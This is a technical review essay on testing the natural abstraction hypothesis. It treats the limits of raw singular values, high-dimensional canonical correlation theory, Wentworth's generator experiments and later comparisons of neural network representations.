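When signals grow like this, the size of a singular value is a poor measure of shared information. In the chain with w = 1.5, the covariance with the first variable is about 3,300 after 20 steps and 11 million after 40, while the correlation stays at about 0.75. Similarly, the leading singular value for blocks 1 and 3 is over a million times that for blocks 1 and 2. This could mean that blocks 1 and 3 are more strongly correlated, or only that block 3 has a larger variance.

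A cut-off relative to the largest singular value can also discard the more informative dimension. Suppose two blocks share one quantity with a standard deviation of a million and a correlation of 0.3 between the blocks, and another with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The singular values are 3 × 10¹¹ and 0.99. Wentworth's rule keeps the first quantity, which carries 0.07 bits, and discards the second, which carries 2.8 bits.

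What a small singular value does imply depends on the directions in which each block varies least. Recall that the canonical correlations are the singular values of $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{xy}\,\Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2}$. Multiplying by a matrix can enlarge a singular value by at most that matrix's own largest singular value. For $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}$ this is $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_{xx})}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, the variance of the block's least variable direction. If $s_i$ is the i-th raw singular value, then

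$$\rho_i \;\le\; \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_{xx})\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_{yy})}}$$

The noise in each variable keeps these smallest eigenvalues away from zero. Write the whole network as $x = Wx + e$, where W holds the weights and e is noise of variance σ². The covariance matrix of all the variables is then

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2\,(I-W)^{-1}(I-W)^{-\top}$$

so no direction in any block has a variance below $\sigma^2/\lVert I-W\rVert^2$, where the double bars stand for the largest singular value. For about three parents per variable and weights of variance 2/3, a rough estimate puts $\lVert I-W\rVert^2$ below 50. If the noise has variance 1, it follows that $\rho_i \le 50\,s_i$.

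For blocks 1 and 2, this supports Wentworth's count. The fourth singular value is 0.001, so the fourth canonical correlation is at most about 0.05. Allowing for a rounding error of 10⁻⁸ of the largest singular value raises the limit to 0.35, which corresponds to less than 0.1 bits of mutual information. These blocks therefore have at most three strong canonical correlations. They could have fewer, because a weak correlation between directions with very large variance can also produce a large singular value.

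The bound gives much less support to the estimate of "probably three" dimensions for blocks 1 and 3. The fourth singular value is 2,200, which is compatible with any correlation. Even if every value in the table is exact, the bound first becomes useful at the ninth singular value, where it limits the correlation to 0.03. Up to eight dimensions could therefore carry substantial information, and the estimate of three reflects only the limits of the arithmetic.

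Computing the canonical correlations directly would settle the matter. The covariances come from the known weights, so they have no sampling error. But the variances in block 1 probably range from below 1 to many billions, and whitening it would require more digits than standard arithmetic keeps.

### Whether one block would be enough

The agreement between the leading directions has a similar weakness. Suppose one direction in X has a standard deviation of 1,000 and another, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 1. One distant variable has a correlation of 0.1 with the first direction and 0.9 with the second. Another distant variable has these correlations reversed. Their covariances with X are proportional to (100, 0.9) and (900, 0.1), respectively. These vectors are less than 1 degree apart, because the first direction's variance dominates both. After whitening, they are 77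 degrees apart.

If this is why Wentworth's vectors agreed, principal component analysis of block 1 alone would have given the same two directions. A commenter on *Computing Natural Abstractions* asked whether it would, and guessed that the results would be highly correlated. They expected the first component to be a kind of average over the block, and the second to be a difference between its top and bottom.

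Wentworth replied that PCA should roughly work if X is large enough to contain several chunks that are far apart. Noise stops most information from travelling far, even within X. The information that does travel far appears in many of X's variables, so those variables vary together. It is also the information likely to travel beyond X. By the same reasoning, he expected PCA on X together with many distant blocks to recover the summary of X.

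The commenter was thinking of smaller blocks, where PCA would probably mix the information that matters far away with internal dynamics invisible from outside. They also suggested that the SVD might work equally well on designed and natural systems, while PCA might do worse on designed ones because designers often keep noise low and remove redundancy.

Wentworth's argument explains why the two methods might agree, but it does not guarantee agreement. In the earlier microphone example, the hum was the loudest thing in X and appeared in both of its variables, but it was absent from Y. An easy test would be to compare the principal components of block 1 with the two sets of singular vectors. If they matched, the figure of 0.996 would mainly reflect the variances within block 1.

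### Physical systems and human concepts

Much of the result is expected in any long linear system where some directions fade faster than others, but the theory does not predict how quickly the directions separate in a mesh. With dense random mixing in layers of 100 variables, the first singular value would need about 460 layers to become ten times the second. In Wentworth's mesh, with blocks perhaps a hundred steps apart, the first singular value was about 4,900 times the second for one pair of blocks and 13 times for the other. Unequal variances within the blocks explain some of the difference, but the simulation still suggests that a sparse local network can separate its signals much faster than dense mixing.

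Random weights also leave out a kind of structure common in engineered and living systems. One commenter pointed out that optimised systems control certain quantities by adjusting many parameters together, which rarely happens by chance. A good thermostat, for example, holds a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, so the room's temperature doesn't correlate with the temperature outside, even though heat flows through the walls. The information about the weather is in the heater's fuel use instead.

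Another commenter on the project update in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* noted that the network had no feedback loops and suggested linear systems with feedback as a next step. Wentworth had instead hoped to reach nonlinear systems through local linear approximations, but he gave up on that approach within six months because it fails for chaotic systems.

Wentworth had also thought that the method could in principle work directly on machine learning systems, if the network were large and deep, linear approximations worked very well in it, and, ideally, its variables were Gaussian. He called this a potentially very powerful transparency tool for anyone with such a model.

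Like any low-rank measurement, the simulation is evidence only about abstractability. A test of human-compatibility would need a simulated gear or gas, for which people already have words such as "angle" and "temperature". The same procedure produced both summaries of block 1, so their agreement is not evidence of convergence.

### The 2023 critique

In 2023, Jenner, Lang and Chan reviewed Wentworth's research programme in *Natural Abstractions*. They skipped the linear work because he had already moved on from it, and focused on the theorems that followed. One of their main objections was that none of these theorems shows that the summaries have few dimensions.

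The telephone theorem does not limit how much information can be perfectly conserved. For example, a thousand noiseless wires satisfy the theorem and carry a thousand separate signals. Wentworth nevertheless wrote that abstractability was "now basically proven", while noting that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Jenner and colleagues replied that abstractability is precisely the claim that this dimension is low. They strongly agreed that the universe has good low-dimensional summaries, but based this on intuition and examples.

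They also objected that the theorems concern infinite distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases that information well before it reaches another galaxy. Most useful abstractions are similarly limited in range, so the important quantity is the number of dimensions that survive at a moderate distance. Wentworth's simulation addresses this question, but only for one kind of network.

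They also complained about the lack of experiments. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and three times during 2021 he had seemed optimistic about testing it soon. Almost two years after he announced the project, Jenner and colleagues found that there had still been no major empirical test. It seems fair not to count the linear simulation as one, because Wentworth's own plan called for a realistic system and he described the linear work in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* as a proof of concept.

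Wentworth largely accepted the point about dimension, replying that he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume that there would be few conserved quantities, which he now thought was arguably false in general. He conceded less about experiments. He had run some fairly simple checks the previous summer on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and he said that he ran experiments to find the right answers, not to provide an impressive defensible proof.

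One of the three reviewers later wrote that they stood by the critique. The reviewer recalled finding little disagreement with Wentworth in their exchange, but still found his writing about the programme far more optimistic than their own view.

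## Telling shared structure from sampling noise

Wentworth computed his covariances from the weights of a network he had built, so they contained no sampling error. For a trained neural network, or any system without known equations, researchers have to estimate covariances from n samples. Canonical correlation analysis then finds strong correlations between blocks that share nothing, unless n is much larger than the number of variables.

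### Why sample correlations are too high

If two blocks of variables, X and Y, are independent, any correlation between them in a sample is noise, and fitting weights to that noise makes the correlation larger. With 100 Gaussian variables in each block and 1,000 samples, one variable from X and one from Y typically have a sample correlation of about 0.03 in size, which is $1/\sqrt{1000}$. If we replace the Y variable with the weighted sum of all 100 Y variables that correlates best with the X variable, the squared correlation averages 100/1,000, so the correlation is about 0.32. Canonical correlation analysis chooses the weights on X as well, which raises the largest correlation to about 0.6.

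With few enough samples, some sample canonical correlations are exactly 1 whatever the data. The n sampled values of a variable form a vector in n-dimensional space. The p variables of X span a p-dimensional subspace, the q variables of Y span a q-dimensional one, and the sample canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two. If p + q exceeds n, the subspaces must share at least a line, as two planes through the origin do in three-dimensional space, and at least p + q − n of the correlations are 1 (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024, *Canonical Correlation Analysis*). Subtracting the sample means removes one dimension, so the first correlation of 1 appears when p + q equals n. If Y alone has n or more variables, some weighted sum of them reproduces any X variable perfectly, and every canonical correlation is 1.

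### Wachter's law

In 1980 Kenneth Wachter worked out how the sample correlations of independent blocks spread out when p, q and n are all large. Write $\kappa_x = p/n$ and $\kappa_y = q/n$, with $\kappa_x + \kappa_y < 1$, and let $\kappa$ be the smaller of the two. The squared sample correlations x then follow the density

$$f(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(x-\lambda_-)(\lambda_+-x)}}{2\pi\kappa\, x(1-x)}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \Big(\sqrt{\kappa_x(1-\kappa_y)} \pm \sqrt{\kappa_y(1-\kappa_x)}\Big)^2$$

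between $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$, and almost none fall outside. The covariances within each block do not matter, because canonical correlations are unaffected by invertible linear changes to a block.

For two uncorrelated blocks of 100 variables and 1,000 samples, both κ's are 0.1. Each square root is then $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$, so $\lambda_+ = 0.36$ and the largest sample correlation is close to 0.6. Half of the 100 sample correlations exceed 0.26, and over 40 exceed 0.3. A researcher who used 0.3 as a cut-off would therefore report an effective rank of over 40 when the true rank is zero. Applying the Gaussian formula for mutual information to these correlations gives about 8 bits.

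The largest correlation varies little from sample to sample. Its square follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes the largest eigenvalue of many kinds of random matrix. Here that distribution gives a correlation of 0.59, give or take 0.01, so a test at the 5% level would reject independence only if the largest correlation exceeded about 0.61.

The table shows how the sample size changes the picture for two blocks of 100 variables. The last column is explained below.

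| Samples | Largest sample correlation if nothing is shared | Spurious bits | Weakest true correlation that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.87 | 25 | 0.58 |
| 250 | 0.98 | 53 | 0.82 |

Bringing the largest spurious correlation down to 0.1 would take about 40,000 samples, or 400 per variable in each block.

### The detection threshold

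Suppose now that the blocks really share one dimension, with a true canonical correlation ρ. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis*, building on earlier work by Bao and others, describe what happens to the largest sample correlation. It separates from the rest only if

$$\rho^2 > \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_x\kappa_y}{(1-\kappa_x)(1-\kappa_y)}}$$

With 100 variables per block and 1,000 samples, the right-hand side is 1/9, so ρ must exceed 1/3. Below that, the largest sample correlation sits at the edge of Wachter's law, as it would if nothing were shared. Above it, the squared sample correlation approaches

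$$z = \frac{\big((1-\kappa_x)\rho^2+\kappa_x\big)\big((1-\kappa_y)\rho^2+\kappa_y\big)}{\rho^2}$$

This is always larger than $\rho^2$. A true correlation of 0.5, for example, appears as 0.65. Solving the formula for $\rho^2$ corrects an observed 0.65 back to 0.5.

The weights are harder to repair. Bykhovskaya and Gorin proved that the estimated variates stay at a fixed angle to the true ones, however large the data set, as long as the ratios of variables to samples stay the same. Pu, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Sample Canonical Direction Alignment in High-Dimensional Spiked CCA*, found the corresponding limit for the weights themselves. For whitened blocks, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights on X approaches $1/(1+d)$, where

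$$d = \frac{\kappa_x(1-\rho^2)\big((1-\kappa_y)\rho^2+\kappa_y\big)}{(1-\kappa_x)(1-\kappa_y)\rho^4-\kappa_x\kappa_y}$$

Below the threshold, the squared cosine goes to zero. This cosine is also the correlation that the estimated variate would have with the true one on new data. The estimated pair's correlation with each other on new data is therefore ρ times the cosine for X times the cosine for Y. For 100 variables per block and 1,000 samples:

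| True correlation | Largest sample correlation | Estimated variate's correlation with the true one | Estimated pair's correlation on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Pu and colleagues also show how to estimate the cosine from data by correcting the sample correlation and then substituting the result into the formula for d.

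A cleverer method that uses only the sample canonical correlations probably could not find weaker correlations with certainty. Bykhovskaya and Gorin cite a result by Johnstone and Onatski that, below the threshold, the probabilities of the observed correlations with and without a signal stay within a finite ratio of each other. More information about the blocks helps. Du, Hu and Lepsveridze (2026), in *Optimal Spectral Algorithms for Correlated Two-view Models in High Dimensions*, assume that each block is known to be white noise apart from its link to the other. They combine the sample covariances within and between the blocks into one matrix, whose top eigenvector reveals the shared direction whenever $\rho > (\kappa_x\kappa_y)^{1/4}$. They prove that no method succeeds below this value.

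With 1,000 samples the threshold falls only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.32. The gain is much larger when samples are scarce relative to the number of variables. Du and colleagues simulated 5,000 variables per block and 10,000 samples, where ordinary canonical correlation analysis has a threshold of 1 and cannot detect any correlation. Their method had a threshold of 0.71 and clearly detected a true correlation of 0.85. However, it requires the covariances within each block, which are rarely known. It might be possible to learn them from unpaired data, for instance when there are many recordings of X alone and Y alone but few of both at once.

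### Counting shared dimensions in real data

If a few distinct correlations exceed the threshold, each one produces its own outlier. A better way to count shared dimensions than using a fixed cut-off is therefore to plot the squared sample correlations, check that most of them follow Wachter's law, and count those beyond its upper edge. Bykhovskaya and Gorin did this with ten years (521 weeks) of weekly returns for 80 stocks that follow the business cycle and 80 that do not. For data of this size, the edge is at an unsquared correlation of about 0.72. Three correlations lay clearly beyond it, and the rest matched the law.

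However, the count includes only strong links, so it can be lower than the rank. In the stock data, any true correlation below about 0.43 would have gone undetected. Wachter's law also no longer describes the bulk if a sizeable fraction of the true correlations are above zero, as when they decline gradually with no gap. Bykhovskaya and Gorin know of no optimal correction for that case.

The samples also have to be close to independent, though the variables need not be exactly Gaussian. Successive snapshots of a slowly changing simulation carry much less information than the same number of separate runs. Treating the snapshots as independent sets the edge too low, so noise is mistaken for shared structure.

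### Remedies and their costs

Ridge regularisation mixes each within-block covariance matrix with the identity, which keeps the matrices invertible when variables outnumber samples. But it favours directions with large variance, so the answer again depends on the units of measurement, and Wachter's law no longer gives the null distribution. The amount of mixing can be chosen by cross-validation, which scores each setting on data left out of the fit. In simulations, Wells and colleagues found that cross-validation usually chose nearly the best setting, and that regularised methods often captured a lot of correlation even though their weights were far from the true ones.

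Sparse methods assume that only a few variables in each block have non-zero weights. *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity* (2025) argues that existing versions sacrifice either speed or statistical rigour, and recasts the problem as a regression to avoid this trade-off. The sparsity assumption itself may be false, which is a more basic problem. Wells and colleagues find it hard to justify for real data, and it seems wrong for a gear, where every atom in a patch carries a little information about the gear's angle.

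Their alternative assumes instead that most pairs of variables are conditionally independent given all the others. It did better than ridge and sparse canonical correlation analysis on a wide range of measures in their gut-data simulations. The assumption suits physical systems with local interactions much better, because each variable is directly linked only to its neighbours. The method would be the natural first choice for testing abstractability from samples.

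The simplest check is to fit the weights on part of the data and measure the correlations on the rest, where chance agreement no longer inflates them. The held-out figure underestimates the true correlation, however, because the fitted weights are imperfect. In the example above, a true correlation of 0.5 gives 0.65 on the data used for fitting and 0.31 on new data. Holding data back also weakens the fit. Setting aside half of 1,000 samples raises the detection threshold from 0.33 to 0.5, which would make that same correlation barely detectable. Five-fold cross-validation fits on 800 samples at a time, so it raises the threshold only to 0.38, but it requires five fits.

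A permutation test estimates the null distribution by shuffling the samples of Y so that they no longer match those of X, recomputing the largest correlation, and repeating this about a thousand times. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, it is significant at the 5% level. The test needs no Gaussian assumption, and it works with ridge and sparse methods, for which no simple formula exists. It requires about a thousand fits, though, and simple shuffling is not valid for time series, because their samples are not interchangeable. When p + q exceeds n, the test does not help the ordinary method, because the shuffled data also give correlations of 1. Rejecting independence shows only that the blocks share something, and testing the second and later dimensions requires removing the earlier ones first.

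### Reducing both blocks together or each alone

Researchers often compress each block separately with principal component analysis before comparing them, partly to cope with a shortage of samples. In his Emory University master's thesis, *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction*, Abdelaleem (2023) tested this practice on simulated pairs of blocks with 1,000 variables per block. Each variable was a random mixture of one signal shared by both blocks, one or 30 "self signals" private to its own block, and independent noise. The signals' variance per variable ranged from 0.1 to 1 times the noise variance, and the sample sizes were 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000.

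He fitted each method on one data set and scored it on another by how much of the shared correlation it recovered, with 1 as a perfect score. He then subtracted the score for pure random numbers, which can be large. Two independent sets of 30 variables have 900 sample correlations between them, each with a mean square of about 1/n. His measure, the square root of their summed squares, is therefore 3.0 with 100 samples, three times the real shared correlation, and still 0.55 with 3,000. He acknowledges that subtracting this baseline is a practical fix without much rigorous justification.

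These are the results when each method kept a single dimension:

| Method | One self signal | 30 self signals |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on each block | Fails if the self signal is stronger than the shared one | Fails even if the two kinds are about equally strong |
| PLS | Nearly perfect | Worse, but improves with many samples |
| Ordinary CCA | Nothing with few samples, nearly perfect with 3,000 | The same |
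| Ridge CCA | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |

More samples hardly helped PCA, because it kept the direction with the most variance, which was a self signal rather than noise. It could find the shared signal at every strength only if it kept enough dimensions for all the signals. With 30 self signals, keeping 30 dimensions was not enough, but keeping 31 was. Even then, the score stayed well below 1 because the extra dimensions brought in noise.

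In another experiment with ten shared signals and 1,000 samples, ridge CCA scored highest when it kept about ten dimensions, almost regardless of the number and strength of the self signals. PCA scored highest when it kept as many dimensions as there were shared and self signals combined. Abdelaleem suggests using the difference between these two numbers to count both kinds of signal. The ridge CCA result is the useful one for a test of abstractability, because it shows that held-out performance stops improving once the method has kept all the dimensions that the blocks share.

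The study provides good evidence for ridge CCA, which never did worse than PCA in it. This evidence does not extend to every joint method, since ordinary CCA found nothing when samples were few. The results are also less informative about weak links than the term "weak signals" suggests. Each variable may contain only a faint trace of the shared signal, but averaging over 1,000 variables removes most of the noise. Even at the lowest strength, where the signal has a tenth of the noise variance in each variable, the true canonical correlation is about 0.99. The threshold for ordinary CCA with 3,000 samples is 0.71, so the theory predicts its success there. Ridge CCA's success with 100 samples shows that regularisation can find one nearly perfect link hidden among many variables. A link with a true correlation of 0.3 would be a much harder test.

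## Experiments on trained neural networks

Wentworth's three conditions for using his covariance test on a neural network were near-linear behaviour, roughly Gaussian variables, and a large, deep graph of computations. Today's networks don't fully meet any of them. Later experiments have mostly tested narrower claims, for example about what happens when a single generated image changes slightly, or how similar two networks are.

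### How far networks meet the conditions

A network's output cannot be a linear function of its input, or a linear regression could replace the network. The essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* argues that networks are nevertheless close to linear inside, because most features correspond to directions in the activations. Moving along one such direction in an image generator puts sunglasses on a face, and erasing a few directions can remove a concept from a model. Its author guessed that representations are about 90% linear, called the number completely uncalibrated, and raised the possibility that people notice only the linear features. One commenter cited an experiment in which a nonlinear method erased part of a concept but other nonlinear methods could still recover it.

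In a comment, Wentworth suggested a reason for the linearity. If chunks of a system are independent given a few summary variables, the log-probability of the whole state is roughly the sum of the chunks' log-probabilities. Summaries should then add up across chunks, as energy does in physics. He called the approximation very loose.

The covariance test requires distant blocks to depend on each other linearly. Even perfectly linear features would not satisfy this first condition, because the layers between the blocks apply nonlinear functions.

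Another problem is that few blocks in a transformer, the design behind most language models, are far apart in Wentworth's sense. Each position in a text can use information from any earlier position in one step. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) compares this to mean-field theory in physics, where everything interacts with everything else regardless of distance. Each layer also adds its result to a running total that all later layers take as input, so even the first and last layers have a short path between them.

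### The covariance of two image patches

A smooth nonlinear network is still nearly linear over a small enough range. Suppose a generator turns k numbers, the latent vector, into an image. Start from one latent vector and add a small Gaussian change δ whose k entries are independent with variance σ². Each pixel then changes by roughly a weighted sum of these entries, and the weights are the pixel's derivatives. For a patch A of the image, the Jacobian $J_A$ is the table of these derivatives, with one row per pixel and one column per latent number. If A and B now stand for the changes in two patches, then

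$$A \approx J_A\,\delta, \qquad B \approx J_B\,\delta, \qquad \Sigma_{AB} \approx J_A\, E[\delta\delta^\top]\, J_B^\top = \sigma^2 J_A J_B^\top$$

The SVD of $J_A J_B^\top$ is therefore a local version of the 2021 test. It has no sampling error, because standard software computes the derivatives directly.

For example, let the first latent number control a digit's slant, the second a hook at the top and the third a loop at the bottom. With two pixels in the top patch A and two in the bottom patch B, the Jacobians might be

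$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1\\ 3 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_A J_B^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 6\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

The product has rank one because the slant is the only thing that affects both patches. Subtracting A's second pixel from its first recovers the slant exactly.

The rank cannot exceed k, however many pixels the patches contain. The generator's design therefore guarantees a rank far below the number of pixels, so only a rank well below k is evidence of abstractability.

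Whitening causes another problem because the generator adds no noise to its pixels. Without noise, each canonical correlation is the cosine of an angle between the row spaces of $J_A$ and $J_B$. If each patch responds even faintly to every direction in the latent space, both row spaces are the whole latent space and all k canonical correlations equal 1. As with very smooth fields, the number of strong links depends on how much noise one assumes.

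The test is also local because the Jacobian changes from image to image. Two patches can share information about slant near one digit and about stroke width near another, so a low rank at every image does not guarantee that one short summary works for all images.

### Wentworth's experiments on handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Wentworth first tried a simple MNIST classifier, in connection with a hypothesis about the breadth of the optimum that training finds. A handful of images that the classifier got wrong or barely got right dominated all the effects, and the phenomenon he had hypothesised mattered little.

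This is what one would expect if the measurement used gradients of the usual training loss. The gradient with respect to the correct digit's score has size one minus the probability the classifier gives that digit. That is 0.001 for an image whose correct digit gets 99.9% and 0.9 for one whose correct digit gets 10%. Covariances of gradients involve squares, so the second image counts as much as 810,000 images like the first, more than MNIST contains. Another researcher suggested reweighting the images. Wentworth said something like this might work, but he had spent little time on it before moving to a generator.

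The experiment on a small MNIST generator went much better. For each patch of the image, Wentworth took the SVD of the Jacobian to find the latent directions that the patch responds to. Patches that did not touch depended strongly on the same few directions. Once he held those directions fixed, the patches were roughly independent, meaning that they no longer responded strongly to the same directions. A rough, local version of abstractability predicts this pattern.

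He also compared two generators trained on the same data. He found a latent vector for each that produced approximately the same image, then took the SVD of each generator's full Jacobian. Large singular values correspond to easy changes to the image, and values near zero correspond to changes that no small move in the latent space can produce. Roughly the same changes were possible in both networks.

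Wentworth called all this "rough heuristic testing" and gave no singular values, patch sizes or latent dimensions. The latent dimension is the most important omission, because sharing only five directions would be striking if the generator had a hundred latent dimensions, but not if it had six.

The other researcher objected that such methods describe how a network behaves on realistic data, and that networks with very different internals can behave identically there. A two-layer linear generator shows the problem. If its layers multiply by $W_1$ and then $W_2$, its Jacobian is

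$$J = W_2 W_1 = (W_2M^{-1})(MW_1)$$

for any invertible matrix M. Changing M changes every hidden activation but leaves J, and therefore every patch covariance, exactly as it was. Wentworth agreed that the experiment said little about internals.

The objection also makes the agreement between the two generators weaker evidence of convergence. Both learned to imitate the same digits, so near any digit both should allow the changes that real handwriting allows, even if their latent variables are quite different.

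### The image editor

Wentworth and Lorell returned to image generators in late 2023. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), they spent three to four months trying to build an image editor on top of a standard generator. The editor would find natural latents (variables that satisfy the mediation and redundancy conditions) inside the network and let a user change them. They hoped these edits would feel like changing things a person would recognise in the picture.

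Wentworth and Lorell deliberately tried the easiest and crudest option at every step. The editor did not work very well, and Wentworth thought it was worse that the failure had taught them almost nothing. They both came to regard the project as a major mistake.

In the comments, he said that the degree of success was about the same as in the MNIST experiment, but he was now applying a stricter standard. Earlier he had counted moving "any stuff in any natural way at all" as a success, whereas the editor was supposed to do things like move one person's head. The later result therefore does not contradict the earlier one, but it suggests that finding a few shared directions is far from finding human concepts, which human-compatibility requires.

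The same post defends working on image networks rather than language models. Wentworth is interested in patterns in the physical world, and he thinks pixels have a simpler relation to that world than words do. Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that an image is a grid of colours seen from one angle, while in text much of the scene has already been turned into concepts. Wentworth replied that this preprocessing is one of the main things to understand.

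The 2024 post also mentioned a new project with an image generator, but *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) reports no result from it. There, Wentworth separates two routes to understanding natural abstraction. One starts from the properties of physical systems and has been his main focus for several years. The other trains different networks on data from the physical world and looks for convergence in what they represent. He describes the second as much more wide open and says that nobody yet has a general account of how structure in the environment ends up inside a network.

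### Comparing layers and networks

Other researchers had been applying canonical correlation analysis to hidden layers since 2017, for reasons unrelated to Wentworth's hypothesis. In that work, X and Y are two layers' activations on the same inputs rather than distant parts of one system, and the layers may belong to different networks, so high correlations are evidence about convergence rather than abstractability.

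Raghu and colleagues introduced the first widely used method for comparing network layers, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), in 2017. It runs the same images through two networks, reduces each layer to the principal components that account for 99% of its variance, and averages the canonical correlations between the reduced layers. Raghu and colleagues also used SVCCA to compare layers during training with their final state, and found that layers near the input settle first. In 2018, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio replaced the plain average with one weighted towards the canonical variates that account for more of a layer's activity. They found that networks that generalise end up more alike than networks that memorise random labels.

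These measures have two well-known faults. A layer often has thousands of units, so sampling noise inflates the correlations unless there are many more inputs than units. Canonical correlations also ignore variance, so a direction that accounts for most of the layer's activity counts no more than one that barely varies.

In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which became the standard replacement. Its linear version is

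$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert\Sigma_{xy}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Sigma_{xx}\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_{yy}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is also the sum of the squared singular values of the cross-covariance, so CKA belongs with the raw SVD rather than with canonical correlation analysis. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten identical networks from different random starts and asked each measure to match corresponding layers. CKA succeeded about 99% of the time, and the methods based on canonical correlation at most about 15%.

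CKA has the opposite fault, in that a single high-variance direction can dominate it. Suppose two layers, each with 100 uncorrelated directions, share one direction exactly. That direction has a standard deviation of 10, while the other 99 have a standard deviation of 1 and no relation to the other layer. CKA is then 10,000/10,099, or 0.99, which suggests that the layers are nearly identical, while the average canonical correlation is 0.01, which suggests that they are unrelated. Neither number shows that the layers share one high-variance direction and nothing else, but the full list of canonical correlations and variances would.

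Ding, Denain and Steinhardt showed in 2021 that centered kernel alignment (CKA) can miss the deletion of low-variance directions that a network needs for accurate answers. In 2022, Davari and colleagues showed that one can change CKA a great deal without substantially changing what a network does.

Recently, researchers have often compared local neighbourhoods instead, checking whether two models place the same items close together. This work produced the EPFL finding that models agree locally but can differ globally. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, also point to comparisons between items with the same meaning, such as an image and its caption or a sentence and its translation. To study the contents of a single model, many researchers now use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.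 These features are zero most of the time, so their distributions are far from Gaussian.

### Modes of sequence data

The SVD can also describe the data that a network learns from. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, apply it to text. Let x be a short sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), y the sequence that follows, and q their probabilities in the data. Chen and Murfet's modes are the singular vectors of a matrix with one row for each y and one column for each x:

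$$M_{yx} = q(y\mid x)\sqrt{q(x)} = \frac{q(x,y)}{\sqrt{q(x)}}$$

Canonical correlation analysis of the same data would also divide by $\sqrt{q(y)}$, so this matrix is whitened on one side only, which gives more weight to common continuations. Suppose x is always followed by y, and y never occurs after anything else. The canonical correlation between the two events is 1 however rare they are, but the singular value of the mode is $\sqrt{q(x)}$, which is 0.01 if the pair has a probability of one in 10,000.

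A more typical mode consists of many different contexts that all lead to the same y. If y always follows these contexts and never follows others, the singular value is $\sqrt{q(y)}$. (Chen and Murfet's printed formula has an extra factor, the square root of the number of contexts, which does not follow from their own weighting.)

The examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, come from an SVD of the conditional probabilities without the weight $\sqrt{q(x)}$. One mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the word "to". Another links an open bracket and a numeral to the closing bracket, and others involve commas and line breaks. Here, n contexts that always lead to the same y give a singular value of $\sqrt n$. The mode for "to" has a singular value of 46.18, so it represents about 2,100 different contexts. Each context, common or rare, counts equally,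 so the ranking of modes partly reflects how many distinct phrases English has for each purpose.

Chen and Murfet mainly study the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as the error tolerance tightens. They prove that if a network's gradients hardly respond to the weak modes, the usual sampling procedure for estimating this coefficient behaves almost as though those modes were missing from the data. They argue that this condition is plausible but do not measure it in a trained network. If it holds, the result gives researchers a reason to ignore small singular values. However, x and y are adjacent here, so the result does not show what information survives at a distance.

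### Dependence between distant words

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) computed matrices of the covariances between every vocabulary token at one position and every vocabulary token n positions later. A small number of singular directions accounted for a large part of each matrix. The largest singular value fell roughly as $n^{-0.88}$ in TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and as $n^{-0.94}$ in Wikipedia articles at distances up to about 32 tokens. Multiplying the distance by ten therefore divides this value by about eight. In a noisy chain with a fixed loss per step, the decline would be exponential and soon much steeper.

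These covariances also predict how networks improve with more data. Sampling noise in a covariance estimated from P tokens is of order $1/\sqrt P$, so a model can use a dependence at distance n only once the covariance there exceeds this noise. For TinyStories, ten times more data should extend the usable distance by a factor of about 3.7. Cagnetta and colleagues combined this growth in usable distance with the rate at which longer contexts make the next token easier to predict. They predicted that error falls as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.185, and the learning curves of networks they trained from scratch agreed.

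Weaker dependence extends much further. Scheibner and colleagues estimated the mutual information between single characters in a large web corpus. It drops sharply over the first five to ten characters, then declines slowly, roughly as distance to the power −0.12, out to thousands of characters. At that rate, a tenfold increase in distance removes about a quarter of the information. One possible explanation is that a whole document shares a hidden variable such as its topic, which would be a good candidate for a natural latent. Scheibner and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because language models keep predicting better as the context grows to about 10,000 characters. If a shared topic were the full explanation, the words would have to be almost fully determined once the topic was known.

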